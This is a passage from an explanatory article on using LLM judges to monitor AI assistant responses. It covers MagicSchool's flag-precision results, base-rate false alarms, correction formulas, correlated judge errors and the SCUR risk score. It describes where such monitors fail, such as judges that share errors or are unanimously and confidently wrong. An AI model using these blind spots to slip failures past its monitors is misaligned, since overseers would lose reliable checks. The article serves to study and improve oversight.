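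| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Flag precision (share of flags that are correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, lowest to highest judge | 73–100% | 100% for all 21 |

The two precision figures come from different kinds of audit. People checked all 88 later flags, but fixed rules dismissed many of the earlier ones, so the first audit may have missed some correct flags. Even if the earlier flags had included all 43 failures, though, their precision would have been only about 1%.

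The judges also varied widely around the 48.9% average. All 30 flags for malformed or broken-off responses were correct, which leaves 13 correct flags among the other 58, or 22%. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were wrong. (One caption in the paper calls them correct, but that would bring the total of correct flags above 43.) The results exclude five judges that check whether responses follow instructions. The team left these out of the new system because they still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test responses.

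### What the synthetic cases cannot show

A judge that catches every egregious test case may still miss real failures. The researchers kept a case only if people and several model judges agreed it was a failure, which removed the cases that judges are most likely to miss. They also used both test sets to choose the final settings, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse. Some samples are also small. For a judge that caught all 12 cases in a sample, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate starts at 73.5%.

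Real failures can be much less obvious. In one case from the first test set, a student in the middle of a conversation about schoolwork mentions having written a note the night before, and the response ignores it. The team rejected candidate versions of the safety judge that passed this response, but could do so only because someone had noticed the case. A failure that no version flagged could have stayed in the set unnoticed.

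In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied automated monitoring of another product, an assistant that takes food and drink orders. People read 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 defects, while the automated check flagged none. The main problem was that the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and never used the judge's notes or scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge's notes described a suspected bug in 125. A company therefore has to test every step between the judge's verdict and the person who reads it.

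### Why an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are failures, and a judge catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the good messages. It would flag 95 failures and 1,998 good messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good messages | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
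| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags (4.5%) are correct, although the judge's balanced accuracy is 96.5%. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and good messages, about 98% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags on the 100,000 messages to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one good message in a thousand.

Judges that check citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of citations were faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct. MagicSchool's 49% precision applies to its difficult test prompts. On real messages, precision could be lower because failures are rarer, or higher because good messages that resemble failures are also rarer.

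Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what the company does with flagged messages. At a minute per message, staff could read all 2,093 in about 35 hours and find 95 of the 100 failures, whereas reading every message would take nearly 1,700 hours. But if the company automatically blocked every flagged message, it would block 1,998 good ones. If two of the shop owner's 400 descriptions make a false promise, this judge would flag about ten descriptions, which she can check in a few minutes.

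### Correcting the overall rate

The company may also want to know how common failures are. The share of flagged messages, 2.093%, is about 21 times too high, but a formula can correct it if both of the judge's error rates are known:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here the formula gives (0.02093 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. It corrects only the total, so staff still don't know which 95 of the 2,093 flags are correct.

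When failures are rare, the result is also very sensitive to the assumed false-flag rate. If the real failure rate were 0.2% and the real false-flag rate 1.9%, the company would report a failure rate of 0.1% if it assumed a false-flag rate of 2%, and a negative one if it assumed 2.1%. To measure a false-flag rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points, staff would have to check about 75,000 good messages by hand. The formula fails for a check that never flags anything, like the one in the ordering assistant, because it then divides zero by zero.

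Error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a balanced accuracy of about 55% on one model's answers and 69% on the other's. Correcting both models' biology results with one set of error rates produced a confident estimate in favour of the less accurate model. MagicSchool would face a similar risk if it used error rates from its synthetic cases to correct figures for real messages.

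Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a related way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. For an average, the basic version is

corrected average = judge's average on all texts + (human average − judge's average) on the labelled texts

Suppose the shop owner's judge passes 76% of her 400 descriptions for plain language. She labels a random 100 of them and passes 80, while the judge passes 77 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 3 points lower than hers, so the corrected pass rate for all 400 is 76 + 3 = 79%. If she and the judge disagree on nine of the 100, this estimate has about a quarter less random error than one based on her labels alone.

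The basic version works badly when failures are as rare as in the monitoring example. With 1,000 labelled messages, the estimated failure rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for the human labels alone, because the judge's many false flags add more noise than its verdicts remove. Fiedler describes a newer version, PPI++, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts don't help. It still corrects only the average and doesn't change any single verdict.

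### Why repeated runs and similar models share errors

As with majority voting, repeated runs help only with errors that vary from run to run. If a judge has a 20% chance of wrongly failing a message on each run, three runs will all fail it 0.8% of the time. If the chance is 95%, all three will fail it 86% of the time.

MagicSchool's results suggest that many of its false alarms recurred across runs. When the team went from one run to three for three of the critical judges, keeping the rubric the same, flags fell by only about 40% on average. In the example with 100,000 messages, removing 40% of the false flags without losing a correct one would raise precision from 4.5% to 7.3%.

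A judge's scores can also be consistent but inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small, older models score 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.275). Qwen2.5 7B was slightly less consistent (92.3%), and its scores correlated slightly better with human ratings (0.340).

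Different models share errors too, probably because their makers train them on similar text with similar methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

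effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would have only about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although people had also disagreed on some of them.

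Agreement is still informative. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found a similar pattern when models answered several rewordings of finance questions. Highly consistent answers were right 94% of the time, and the others 66%. But most answers were highly consistent, so they included 60% of the errors. The models were answering questions rather than judging texts, but a company that reviewed only inconsistent verdicts could miss most of its errors in the same way.

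Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model does not solve the problem either. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent such cases to more expensive models from the same families as their judges, accuracy rose by at most 1.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The stronger models repeated many of the same errors.

### SCUR, a ranking of verdicts by risk

If staff can check only some of a panel's verdicts, they need to know which ones to check first. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for this, called SCUR, which needs no human labels. Published in October 2026, it applies to verdicts with two options and combines three signals:

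- **Uncertainty:** how close the panel's overall preference is to an even split.
- **Mismatch:** how poorly each judge's stated probability fits a prediction based on the other judges. This signal also rises when judges are individually unsure.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the probabilities change when the prompt changes, for example by swapping the two answers or using a stricter rubric.

To calculate all three signals, SCUR first fits a statistical model to the judges' probabilities. The model separates the panel's shared preference on an item from each judge's general leaning and from the effects of changing the prompt. SCUR then converts each signal to a percentile by comparing it with other unlabelled items, and combines the percentiles:

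risk = 1 − ((1 − uncertainty) × (1 − mismatch) × (1 − sensitivity))^(1/3)

With percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Its cube root is about 0.34, so the risk is 1 − 0.34 = 0.66. An average would give 0.53, so the formula gives extra weight to a single high signal.

This matters most when a panel is unanimous. On one pair of answers from Chatbot Arena, every judge preferred answer A, but the human label was B. Uncertainty and mismatch were ordinary, at 0.65 and 0.48, but the judges' probabilities changed sharply when the answers were swapped. The risk score was 0.97, whereas a measure based only on votes would have rated the verdict completely safe.

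The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong on the three largest benchmarks. The last column gives the best result from four simpler measures of uncertainty.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safest half by SCUR | Safest half by the best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

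On Chatbot Arena, the riskier half of the verdicts was therefore wrong about 49% of the time, hardly better than chance. SCUR clearly separates better verdicts from worse ones, but simpler measures already provided most of the benefit. Nearly one in five of the verdicts it ranked safest still disagreed with the human label, though some of those labels are a matter of taste.

SCUR also requires several judges and each judge's probabilities, which many providers do not share. On two smaller benchmarks, Ba and colleagues ran five judges with six versions of the prompt, or 30 calls per item. The score is relative, so half of the items always rank as the safer half, even if the whole panel judges poorly. If every judge confidently makes the same mistake under every prompt, all three signals can be low. They warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict.

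### When people still need to read the messages

A ranking shows which verdicts to check first, but not how many to check. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a cutoff. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the method finds a level of uncertainty below which the judge's verdicts should stay within that rate. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The guarantee covers the accepted verdicts as a group, so any one of them can still be wrong.

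A person should therefore read the message before anyone takes a serious step, such as filing a report about a student, on the basis of a single flag. A system that protects students in real time should also not wait for five runs to agree, because a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule suits a list of possible product improvements but not front-line moderation.

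People also need to read a random sample of the messages that no judge flagged. If a sample of 3,000 contains no failures, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged messages is a failure. But random reading is inefficient for finding very rare failures. In the example with 100,000 messages, the judge missed only five, so staff would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged messages on average to find one. User complaints can reveal failures that neither the judges nor a random sample would find, and MagicSchool bases its synthetic cases partly on these complaints.

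Staff should repeat these checks whenever the judge model, the rubric or the product changes. A fixed set of messages with human labels makes this easier. If MagicSchool had run the upgraded factual accuracy judge on such a set, it could have noticed the change in the judge before the pass rate fell to 11%.
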